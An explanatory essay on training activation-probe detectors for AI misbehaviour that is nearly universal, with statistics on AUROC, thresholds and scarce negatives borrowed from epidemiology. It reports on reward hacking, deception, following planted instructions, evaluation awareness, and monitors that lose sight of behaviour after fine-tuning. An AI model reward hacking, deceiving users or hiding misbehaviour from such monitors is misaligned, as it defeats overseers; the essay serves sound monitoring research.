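# Training behaviour detectors when the unwanted behaviour almost always occurs

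## What a detector learns from, and what is missing when the behaviour is nearly universal

A behaviour detector is a classifier that takes a language model's text, or the numbers the model computes while processing that text, and outputs a score for whether some unwanted behaviour is present. The behaviour might be lying to a user, obeying an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, or passing a coding test by tampering with it. To train a detector, researchers collect cases with the behaviour (positives) and cases without it (negatives), and an algorithm finds features that distinguish the two groups. Positives are usually scarce, but sometimes the behaviour occurs in nearly every case and researchers run short of negatives.

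Ordinary training can make an unwanted behaviour nearly universal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. If the scoring has a flaw, exploiting it (reward hacking) can score as well as doing the task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that under a standard form of this training, "policies converge to a high rate of hacking", where a policy is the model being trained.

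### Probes, scores and thresholds

A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector at every layer. These vectors are called activations. A linear probe, about the simplest detector that uses them, multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies.

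Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two common ways of choosing the direction. Difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negatives from the average activation of the positives:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression instead finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and can turn the score into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. Since a response has many tokens, either kind of probe also needs a rule for getting one score from them, such as using only the last token or averaging over all of them.

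The subtraction gives μ⁻ the same weight as μ⁺, whether μ⁻ averages 5,000 negatives or five. Any average difference between the groups enters θ, whether or not it is relevant to the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio train on matched pairs so that whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction. For deception, they place the same unfinished sentence about Pluto under two system prompts (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one, and they read activations from the sentence only.

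The choice of method can affect accuracy considerably. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models settle conflicts between instructions, reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives) of 0.81 for difference of means and 0.92 for logistic regression. These figures prove less than they seem to, because a model that produces both outcomes has to represent the difference somehow. The researchers therefore also trained a classifier on features of the input alone, to check how much the prompts explain by themselves.

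Plain accuracy is no use when one class dominates. At a behaviour rate of 98%, a detector that answers "present" every time is right 98% of the time. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should intervene in a conversation and when it should stay silent, takes AUROC as its main measure for this reason. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the full formula, in which a tie counts half:

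AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

To act on a ranking, someone has to set a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines two risks that follow: the false alarm risk (flagging a safe case) and the missed detection risk (passing an unsafe one). A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that either risk is low at the chosen threshold. One of Gao's probes, which monitored an AI agent for signs that it would carry out planted instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it flagged none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

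Setting the threshold also uses up negatives. Gao's formula requires at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) independent negatives for 95% confidence that at most a share α of new negatives will trigger the alarm. That is 59 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%, not counting any negatives used to train the probe. A developer with only 200 negatives could not certify a 1% rate even by using all of them to set the threshold.

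The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the behaviour rate. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) flags calls in which an AI agent leaks information. With its threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, only 24% of the calls it flags are real leaks. When a behaviour is nearly universal, the same arithmetic applies to the exceptions. At a behaviour rate of 98%, 10,000 transcripts contain 200 exceptions. A detector that recognises 95% of the exceptions and mistakes 5% of the other transcripts for exceptions would flag 190 real exceptions and 490 false ones, so only 28% of the transcripts it flags would be real exceptions.

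### Reasons to detect something that nearly always happens

Even when "present" is the right answer 98 times in 100, a detector can still help check a fix. After retraining, a developer would like to know whether the behaviour has gone or has only become harder to see in the text. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall during fine-tuning while the behaviour persists.

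Another reason is to date the behaviour. A behaviour that is universal in the finished model was presumably absent earlier in training, and a detector run over saved copies of the model could show when it appeared. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that tracks how far a model moves along certain directions in its activations during fine-tuning. The monitor registers significant drift at about the time the model's responses become measurably misaligned, which is good enough for dating the change but gives little advance warning.

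A detector can also locate the behaviour inside a long transcript. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) score individual tokens to show which names or dates in an answer the model has made up. With token-level labels, there may be enough negative examples even if every answer contains something made up, since most answers presumably also contain tokens that are not.

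Another use is to study the exceptions. If the behaviour is absent from 200 of 10,000 transcripts, whatever those 200 have in common may be a clue to what prevents it. This is the most demanding use because it depends on the scarce cases.

### Too few negatives, none of some kinds, or the wrong ones

A shortage of negatives can mean any of three problems. There may be too few to train or test a detector with confidence. There may be none for some kinds of prompt. Or there may be a fair number, but they differ from the positives in something besides the behaviour, so the detector learns that difference instead. Collecting more of the same data helps with the first problem but may not help with the other two.

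The cost of small numbers is easy to calculate. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use the standard result for how much a measured AUROC varies by luck when the detector is in truth guessing. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives in the test set, the standard error is

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)]

With 9,800 positives and 200 negatives, the standard error is 0.021, which is tolerable. With 30 negatives it is 0.053, so a worthless detector will often score between 0.40 and 0.60. If the researchers hold back 30% of the data for testing, as is common, the test set contains only 9 of those 30 negatives and the standard error rises to nearly 0.1. More positives hardly help, because for large n₊ the expression approaches √[1 / (12 n₋)]. Hai and Li, who study probes for social bias, conclude that a null result in such conditions should be reported as "underpowered"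 rather than "unbiased". The same applies to a detector that seems to find nothing.

For negatives that are missing from whole kinds of prompt, epidemiology has the clearest vocabulary. Its condition is called positivity, or overlap, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, state it like this:

Pr(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0, for a = 0 and a = 1, and for every z that occurs in the target population

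In their setting, A is a treatment, which a patient either receives (1) or does not (0), and Z is the set of patient characteristics that matter. For a detector, A is the behaviour and Z is the kind of prompt. The propensity is the probability that A = 1 for a given z, and the target population is the set of cases to which the result applies. The condition means that every kind of prompt must have a real chance both of producing the behaviour and of not producing it.

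An overall rate of 98% does not show whether positivity holds. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of prompt. If the behaviour occurs 98% of the time on each kind, positivity holds. If it occurs every time on 96 kinds and half the time on the other four, the overall rate is still 98%, but all the negatives come from those four kinds, and a detector can score well just by recognising those kinds of prompt.

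Positivity fails structurally (deterministically) when one of the two outcomes cannot happen, and by chance (stochastically) when both are possible but the sample happens to contain only one. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, give hysterectomy as an example of structural failure, since someone born without a uterus cannot undergo it. Zivich and colleagues show why background knowledge is needed to tell the two kinds of failure apart. In their example, one group of 15 patients contains nobody who went untreated. Such patients may always receive the treatment, or they may go untreated 1% of the time and the sample happened to include no such case. The paper calls the second possibility "unlucky", though at that rate 86% of groups of 15 would contain no untreated patient.

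The remedy depends on whether the failure is due to chance or structural. A chance failure calls for more data, which researchers who study language models, unlike doctors, can collect by running the same prompt again. If the behaviour is absent 1% of the time, 299 independent runs give a 95% chance of catching at least one exception. No number of runs will fix a structural failure. Zivich and colleagues' remedies for structural failures include asking a different question and narrowing the target population to cases where both outcomes can occur. Narrowing is legitimate, but as Watson and colleagues note, the result then holds only for the narrower population. Another common remedy, giving extra weight to rare cases, works only if the data contain some.

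With language models, the line between the two is blurry. A model that samples its words at random assigns some tiny probability to almost any response, so strict impossibility is unusual, which is why the definition needs the ε. Zivich and colleagues discuss patients with a penicillin allergy, who sometimes receive penicillin by mistake, but so rarely that the paper still treats the violation as structural. A prompt on which the model departs from its usual behaviour once in a million runs belongs in the same category.

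In the remaining case, negatives exist but differ from the positives in something other than the behaviour. In *Why2Speak*, many negatives were ordinary background dialogue, while the positives came from reconstructed scenarios, so a probe could succeed by telling the two kinds of conversation apart. When the researchers compared cases within the same family of scenarios, the probe's performance at predicting the decision before the model had reasoned about it fell close to that of a text-only baseline.

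von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found something similar in a more deliberate way. Their dataset pairs true answers from an ordinary assistant with false ones that the same model gave in character, as a flat-earther for instance, and they point out that the system prompt alone predicts every label. They then tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on examples built to pull truth apart from its usual companions. In one test the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it, which misleads any probe that has learned obedience in place of truth. Every one of the eight failed at least one of three such tests. Probes can pick up the format of a prompt in much the same way.

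A worked example shows how well such a detector can appear to do. Take the 10,000 transcripts again, with a behaviour rate of 98% and so 200 negatives. Suppose that 170 of the negatives are refusals, in which the model declined the task and had no opportunity to misbehave, and that no positive is a refusal. Now take a detector that responds to refusals and nothing else, scoring 0 for a refusal and 1 for anything else. Against the 170 refusals every positive wins. Against the other 30 negatives every positive ties, which counts half. So

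AUROC = (170/200) × 1 + (30/200) × ½ = 0.925

The detector's accuracy is 99.7%, and all 170 transcripts it marks as exceptions are exceptions. But only 30 of the negatives could have taught it anything about the behaviour, because in those the model did the task without the behaviour. On these 30, the detector's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

The obvious check is to compute AUROC separately for transcripts that are not refusals. The refusals also may not belong in the data. If they all answer one kind of request, which the model always declines, then the behaviour cannot occur for that kind of request and positivity fails structurally. Dropping those requests leaves 9,830 transcripts with a behaviour rate of 99.7%. The imbalance looks worse without them, but it was always this severe among the requests where the behaviour could occur.

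### When the behaviour rate changes

Suppose a developer retrains the model and the behaviour rate falls from 98% to 2%. The old detector's scores, read as probabilities, are now far too high, because they have the old rate built into them. There is a textbook correction, which Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, set out for medical tests. It is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If π₀ is the old rate and π the new one, then

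new log-odds = old log-odds − log[π₀ / (1 − π₀)] + log[π / (1 − π)]

At 98% the odds are 49 to 1, which has a natural logarithm of 3.89, and at 2% the logarithm is −3.89, so the correction lowers the log-odds of every score by about 7.8. For a transcript that scored 0.99, the log-odds fall from 4.6 to −3.2, which gives a corrected score of about 0.04.

This looks drastic, but 0.99 was never much of a score. The detector started from odds of 49 to 1 and arrived at 99 to 1, so the transcript's activations were only about twice as likely under the behaviour as without it. To reach even odds after the fix, a transcript would have needed an original score above 0.9995. (If the researchers balanced the two classes in training, as many do, then π₀ is 0.5 whatever the real rate was, and the shift is only −3.9.)

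The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the rate of positives may change but positives and negatives must each look the same as before. Flores and colleagues argue that this holds in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the same symptoms however common it is. They add that the score must be a meaningful probability. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that it often isn't, because many classifiers are overconfident and need calibrating first. Even a calibrated detector may be unable to tell positives from negatives. If 98% of transcripts show the behaviour, a detector that outputs 0.98 for every transcript is perfectly calibrated, and correcting for a rate of 2% only changes every output to 0.02.

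Label shift seems a doubtful assumption for a language model after a fix. Before the fix, 85% of the refusal detector's negatives were refusals. Suppose that afterwards 10,000 transcripts still include 170 refusals, but there are now 9,800 negatives, nearly all of them ordinary answers without the behaviour. The detector's AUROC then drops from 0.925 to 0.51, although the detector is unchanged. The label-shift correction can't repair this, because it preserves the order of the scores, and AUROC depends only on that order.

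Retraining can also move the activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine model updates. Quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The share of cases with such a drop ranged from 8% for probes on refusal to 57% for probes on private information. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly survived in a different direction. But training a new probe takes labelled examples from the repaired model, and positive examples are scarce after a successful fix. In a targeted test, Duan repaired every stale probe just by realigning the activations, which needs no labels.

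### Evidence from rarer behaviours

Most published detectors were developed for behaviours that are rare or moderately common. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, for instance, consider a future model that misbehaves very rarely. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is moderately common or rare depending on how one measures it. According to figures quoted in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) comes closer to the present case, with experiments that vary the share of positives in the training data from 5% to 95%. But the researchers set those proportions themselves, whereas someone studying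 a nearly universal behaviour has to accept whatever exceptions the model happens to produce.

Much of the evidence therefore has to come from other settings, and some of it transfers poorly. Detectors often do best on contrasts that researchers construct for them. Hai and Li describe a probe for gender that reaches an AUROC of 1.0 on minimal pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on a realistic collection where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separates instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but barely distinguishes spontaneous deception from them. Spontaneous deception made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses from the smaller of the two models tested.

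Swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a result about a handful of positives among thousands of negatives formally also applies to a handful of negatives among thousands of positives. But a rare behaviour is usually one fairly definite thing, such as spam or a lie, while the absence of a common behaviour may be a refusal, a response that broke off early, a misread task, or the model doing what it should have done. A handful of examples can easily miss the last of these.

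## Spam and honesty probes trained with a handful of examples of one class

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes for spam and dishonesty work when trained on ten examples of one class, or even one, and plentiful examples of the other. They first presented this work as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025). The scarce class in their tests is the misbehaviour. Only some of their results carry over to a nearly universal behaviour, where examples of good behaviour are scarce instead.

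### Few against thousands

In the spam task, Gemma-2-9b reads emails from the Enron-Spam dataset, and the probe uses the model's activations after layer 20. In the honesty task, the monitored model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes the text itself. The MASK benchmark first uses a neutral question to establish what the model believes, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed. It then applies pressure, for instance by adding that the user's boss says 1905 and the assistant must agree. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the model knew the right answer, so that the probe would not learn to detect ignorance instead of dishonesty.

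They trained every probe in two ways. The balanced training set had as many abundant examples as scarce ones, while the imbalanced set combined the same scarce examples with all the abundant ones (1,750 emails or 340 honest responses). There were 13 probes from four families:

- linear probes on the activations
- linear probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment
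- probes that compare a case with the average of each class
- attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token

The table shows the five best probes' average gain from the extra examples of the abundant class. Recall is the share of the scarce class that a probe catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the abundant class.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 scarce examples | Recall, 1–10 | AUROC, 50–150 | Recall, 50–150 |
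|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam (probes trained on emails) | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra examples help when the scarce class has ten members or fewer, but hardly affect AUROC once it has fifty. This is probably because a balanced set with ten examples per class represents the abundant class as poorly as the scarce one. When the spam is in text messages, most of the AUROC gain disappears and recall gets slightly worse. The figures are also slightly inflated, because Tyagi and Heimersheim picked the five probes by their AUROC. A researcher with ten examples and none to spare for validation would not know which five to pick.

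When the spam task was repeated on Qwen3 models of different sizes, larger models often needed fewer examples of the scarce class, though on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one.

### Swapping the labels

Swapping the labels, which leaves AUROC unchanged, only reverses the direction of a linear probe: difference of means gives −θ instead of θ, and in logistic regression every weight changes sign. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give a textbook formula that makes the symmetry visible. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, a probe with weights w has

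AUROC = Φ(s / √2), where s = w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(w·Σw)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Swapping the labels reverses both w and the difference in means, so s doesn't change. The AUROC gains in the table should therefore hold whichever class is scarce, provided the scarce class is as uniform as spam. A special type of probe doesn't seem necessary either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared methods on 113 datasets, and adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the ordinary ones gave no meaningful improvement at any class ratio.

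Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends on which class the detector is meant to flag. Tyagi and Heimersheim's 1% limit applies to the abundant class, but in an alarm for a nearly universal behaviour it applies to the scarce class, because each false alarm flags one of the few good cases. When the refusal detector from the earlier example is used to find exceptions, it catches 170 of the 200 negatives with no false alarms, a recall of 85%. When it is used as an alarm for the behaviour, any threshold that flags a positive also flags the other 30 negatives, a false-alarm rate of 15%, so its recall under a 1% limit is zero. Its AUROC is 0.925 in both roles.

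*Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) compared less contrived linear classifiers, which differed in how heavily they penalised each type of error. Here too, the ranking when a classifier must catch nearly every rare case was the reverse of the ranking when it must raise almost no false alarms. The best probe in a study of rare misbehaviour may therefore be a poor choice when good behaviour is rare.

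Swapping the classes also makes the threshold harder to set. Tyagi and Heimersheim could have set a 1% threshold from their abundant examples, but the swapped problem requires 299 of the scarce ones. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a method that controls the error rates of both classes and can leave cases undecided. If either class has too few calibration examples, the method leaves every case undecided.

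The scarce class also becomes more varied after the swap, and there is a theorem about what logistic regression does with variety. Keep the number of scarce examples fixed and let the number of abundant ones grow without limit. Owen showed in 2007, and Glasserman and Li extended the result to many other linear classifiers, that the weights approach a finite limit. For logistic regression, this limit depends on the scarce examples only through their average, x̄. If the abundant class is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, the limit works out as

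w = Σ⁻¹(x̄ − μ)

More abundant examples improve the estimates of μ and Σ but do not change x̄. If 170 of 200 negatives are refusals, x̄ lies 85% of the way from the average of the other 30 to the average refusal, and the probe points mostly toward refusals. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, add that the weights become less stable the further x̄ lies from the abundant class. If the abundant class is normally distributed, the variance of the weights depends exponentially on that distance, measured in standard deviations.

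The theorem is only a rough guide to probes. It requires abundant cases on every side of x̄, and a few thousand examples can't provide that when the activations have thousands of dimensions.

### Class weighting

The standard response to imbalance is to make each scarce example count for more. Logistic regression minimises a sum of penalties, one per example, and class weighting multiplies each penalty by N / (2n), where N is the total number of examples and n is the number in that example's class. With 10 scarce and 1,750 abundant examples, a scarce one gets a weight of 88 and an abundant one about 0.5, so each class contributes 880 in total. (Epidemiologists' propensity weights are different, because they depend on the kind of patient as well as on the group.)

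Tyagi and Heimersheim used class weighting for their linear and sparse-autoencoder probes, and found that it worked better than drawing the scarce examples more often during training. They were therefore already using weighting when they measured the gains from extra abundant data. Weighting also takes a probe out of the limit that Owen described, where only the average of the scarce examples matters, so the position of each one now affects the result. The drawback is that anything peculiar to one of the ten examples now counts 88 times.

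Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, report a case where weighting did not help. They trained probes to recognise unsafe responses from six models, using 600 training prompts from each of two datasets. Between 2% and 12% of responses were unsafe, depending on the model and dataset, so the smallest set of unsafe responses had about a dozen examples. The probes represented each response by its distances to a fixed set of reference examples, which let the researchers move a probe from one model to another.

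On the first dataset, class weighting raised the AUROC of linear probes by 0.004 on the model that supplied the training data and lowered it by 0.021 on other models. On the second dataset, it lowered both figures, by 0.002 and 0.009. It didn't help a small neural network either. It helped attention probes substantially, though they still performed worse than linear probes overall. Bakker and Louizos suggest that an attention probe also has to learn which tokens matter, and that rare examples have little influence on that learning.

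This is roughly what one would expect. Much of the effect of weighting on logistic regression is to shift the intercept, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change AUROC. Weighting is easy and worth trying, but it adds no information about the scarce class.

### Generated examples and coverage

A language model can write more examples of the scarce class. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini the real spam emails and asked for new ones with a different structure, in batches of at most five, rejecting any batch that contained a duplicate. For the five best probes, doubling the scarce class this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. But increasing the class 10-fold or 20-fold made the average probe worse, particularly when there were very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn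 the generator's style, and they found that some of the generated emails were highly similar. Probes that rely on class averages declined most, perhaps because many similar emails shift the average towards them.

They worry that a misaligned superintelligence might be the only system able to write examples of its own misalignment, and that nobody could easily check them. This is less of a problem when good behaviour is the rare class, because examples of it are much easier to commission and check. But the generator would still write only negatives, so a probe could learn to recognise the generator's style.

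In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four language models write the whole training set, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Each probe had to recognise either high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The test data contained 14 kinds of conversation, four to six for each concept. Checkervarty counted how many examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual gain. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

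The results suggest that instruction following needs more data mainly because training on one kind of conversation teaches the probe less about the others, not because the concept is harder to learn. When Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind, all three concepts needed similar amounts of data to reach half of the gain, 7 to 11 generated examples or 9 to 17 real ones. A probe trained on real examples of one kind had a median AUROC on the other kinds of 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instruction following. Leaving one kind out of the real training data reduced the gain on that kind by 5% for high-stakes situations and by about half for instruction following. Checkervarty estimates that coverage explains 79% of the difference in data needs on generated examples and 66% on real ones.

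The absence of a common behaviour probably resembles instruction following more than it resembles the other two concepts. Replies can fail to follow an instruction in ways that have little in common, such as refusing for no reason, drifting back to an earlier answer, or contradicting a document they were supposed to use. The exceptions to a nearly universal behaviour are similarly varied.

Checkervarty offers a rule for budgeting. Take the number of examples that one kind needs by itself and multiply it by

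R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

where K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. For instruction following, with six kinds and T = 0.59, R is 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. On individual kinds the rule is rougher, within a factor of two for most of them.

Probes trained on generated data also stopped improving as more of it was added. Those trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more, while those trained on generated conversations of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. For instruction following, naming the kinds of conversation in the generator's prompt raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators, without adding examples. A developer who wants generated negatives should probably start by reading the real exceptions and listing their kinds.

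### How small a set can be

Hai and Li derive several limits on what a small sample can support, including an upper bound on the gap between a probe's accuracy on its training data and on new data. This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. In their experiments, the gap shrank much more slowly than the bound at ordinary settings, but shrank at closer to the predicted rate when they penalised large weights more heavily.

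A limit of another kind applies when some examples carry no sign of their label. If only a share α of the examples in each class carry one, then in Hai and Li's model no detector of any type can exceed an AUROC of

½ + α(2 − α)/2

In the realistic collection, α is about 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.755, so the probe's 0.70 was close to the best possible score. Collecting more examples of the same quality does not raise the ceiling.

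Hai and Li also show that a small sample can mislead researchers who reuse it. In cross-validation, each example takes a turn in the test set while the others train the probe. When Hai and Li ran this on pure noise, the AUROC varied up to 1.3 times as much as the usual formula implies. Repeating the procedure with five different splits and treating the results as independent raised the error rate from a nominal 5% to between 22% and 37%. They recommend ignoring the repeats and multiplying the standard error by 1.4. With this correction and 9,800 positives, a detector needs an AUROC above 0.55 to count as better than guessing if there are 200 negatives, 0.62 if there are 30, and 0.71 if there are 10. Tyagi and Heimersheim avoided this problem by testing on a separate balanced set. They showed that ten examples can train a useful probe, but a researcher with only those ten could hardly tell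 whether it was useful.

A small set of negatives can improve a probe substantially if the set is representative. On Checkervarty's figures, ten negatives for each of six kinds of prompt, with matching positives, would give a probe at least half of its possible gain on every kind. Those 60 negatives would probably be more useful than 170 refusals.

Having no negatives for one kind of prompt is likely worse than the situation in Checkervarty's experiment, where both classes of the missing kind were absent from training. If the positives remain, the probe can lower its training error by treating features of that kind of prompt as signs of the behaviour. Leaving those positives out prevents this, but the probe then depends entirely on what it learned from other kinds. Class weighting can't help without negatives to weight, and a generator has no real negative of that kind to imitate. If the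 absence is structural, further sampling won't produce one. Nor can anyone measure an AUROC on such prompts, because that requires negatives.

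## Patients who are nearly all treated: trimming, weighting and extrapolation

Epidemiologists face the same shortage when doctors give a drug to almost every patient of a certain kind. *Incremental Propensity Score Interventions* (Choi, 2026) describes 996 patients who had a procedure to open a coronary artery, 698 of whom also received the drug abciximab. Men with a stent, a recent heart attack and no diabetes had a 94% probability of receiving it. Researchers can estimate how such men would have fared without the drug only from the 6% who didn't receive it.

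Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, note that near-certain treatment usually has a reason, such as a protocol that doctors follow for every patient with a certain condition. They argue that the missing comparison doesn't matter for some of these patients. For example, the effect of breastfeeding on infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed is of no practical interest. In medicine, it can therefore be reasonable to leave such patients out. Prompts on which a model always misbehaves are harder to leave out, because they are probably the ones where a developer most wants to fix its behaviour.

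### Weights and the populations they describe

Inverse probability weighting gives each patient a weight of one over the probability of the treatment that the patient actually received. If one patient in 50 of some kind goes untreated, that patient stands in for all 50. With Y for the outcome and e(Z) for the propensity, the average effect of the treatment is

E[A·Y / e(Z)] − E[(1 − A)·Y / (1 − e(Z))]

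This describes the whole population, and it is unbiased in large samples if positivity holds, the propensities are right, and Z includes every characteristic that influences both treatment and outcome. But as e(Z) approaches 1, the weight of an untreated patient grows without limit, and a few people can determine the result. Matsouaka and Zhou measure the loss of precision by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) shows that no standard estimator can avoid this problem, because the smallest variance any of them can reach in large samples goes to infinity as the probability of one treatment approaches zero.

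Most of the alternatives avoid large weights by changing the population. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents them as versions of one formula. A function h(z) sets how much each kind of patient counts, relative to its natural share. Treated patients get the weight h/e and untreated patients get h/(1 − e).

| Method | h | Weight if treated | Weight if untreated | Population described |
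|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | everyone |
| Effect in the treated | e | 1 | e/(1 − e) | patients like the treated |
| Effect in the untreated | 1 − e | (1 − e)/e | 1 | patients like the untreated |
| Trimming | 1 if α < e < 1 − α, otherwise 0 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | patients with propensities between the limits |
| Overlap weights | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e | mainly patients who could go either way |

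When nearly everyone receives the treatment, its effect in the untreated is much easier to estimate than its effect in the treated. Each of the few untreated patients has many treated counterparts, and no weight is large unless some patients have propensities near zero. Estimating the effect in the treated requires an untreated counterpart for every treated patient.

Trimming drops every patient whose propensity is too close to 0 or 1. Matsouaka and Zhou describe the usual limits of 0.1 and 0.9, a rule of thumb from work by Crump and colleagues. The estimate can be unbiased, but only for the patients who remain. Those patients can be hard to describe, because a range of propensities may correspond to an odd mixture of ages, diagnoses and test results.

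Truncation keeps every patient but caps the weights. If a researcher sets every propensity above 0.9 to 0.9, an untreated patient with a propensity of 0.98 gets a weight of 10 instead of 50. The estimate is still meant to describe all patients, but it is now biased because the rare untreated patients represent fewer patients than they should.

*Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) measured this bias in simulated data modelled on an HIV cohort. In one scenario, 90% of patients always started treatment once their immune-cell count fell below 400, while the other 10% could remain untreated. The true effect of current treatment on the log-odds of death was −1.5. Over 1,000 datasets of 500 patients each, the average estimate without capping the weights was −1.82, with a root mean squared error of 0.97. Capping the weights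 at their 1st and 99th percentiles gave −1.24 and reduced the error to 0.64. Capping them at the 5th and 95th percentiles removed most of the estimated effect, giving −0.27, and raised the error to 1.32. In the most severe scenarios, the estimated survival curves showed untreated patients outliving treated ones, and capping the weights made this reversal more pronounced.

Overlap weights need no cut-off. Patients with a propensity of 0.5 count most, and a patient's influence declines smoothly to very little at 0.98. No weight can exceed 1. If the propensities come from a logistic regression, the weighted groups have exactly the same average on every characteristic in the model. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with poor overlap and a correct propensity model, the 95% confidence intervals based on overlap weights covered the true value 95% of the time, but those for the effects in everyone,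 in the treated and in the untreated did not. When the propensity model was wrong, most methods failed.

Overlap weights, however, estimate the effect in a different population. When e is close to 1, e(1 − e) is almost the same as 1 − e, so the result is close to the effect in the untreated. In one of Matsouaka and Zhou's simulations, 80% of patients received the treatment, and its effect varied between patients. The true average effect was 18.99 in everyone, 21.61 in the treated and 8.41 in the untreated, while the effect that overlap weights target was 8.52. In samples of 1,000 patients, inverse weighting gave 19.00 on average and overlap weighting gave 8.47. Both estimates were close to their targets, but someone who took 8.47 as the effect in the whole population would have underestimated it by more than half.

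### Changing the odds of treatment

Choi explains an approach, due to Kennedy, that keeps all the patients and changes the hypothetical treatment policy. Instead of comparing treatment for everyone with treatment for nobody, it estimates what would happen if every patient's odds of treatment were δ times as high. A propensity of e becomes

q = δe / (δe + 1 − e)

At δ = 0.1, the men with a 94% probability of receiving abciximab would have a 61% probability. Patients with a propensity of exactly 0 or 1 keep it, so the method never requires an outcome that could not occur. Estimates with δ below 1 rely more heavily on the few untreated patients, but each untreated patient's weight, (1 − q) / (1 − e) = 1 / (δe + 1 − e), is never more than 1/δ.

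For abciximab, the conventional comparison suggested that giving the drug to everyone instead of nobody would lower six-month mortality by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.4). When Choi varied δ from 0.1 to 10, estimated mortality fell as the odds of treatment rose, but the confidence band included the observed mortality of 2.6% until δ was close to 10. Changing the odds of treatment is more realistic than treating everyone or nobody, but the estimated benefit was much less certain.

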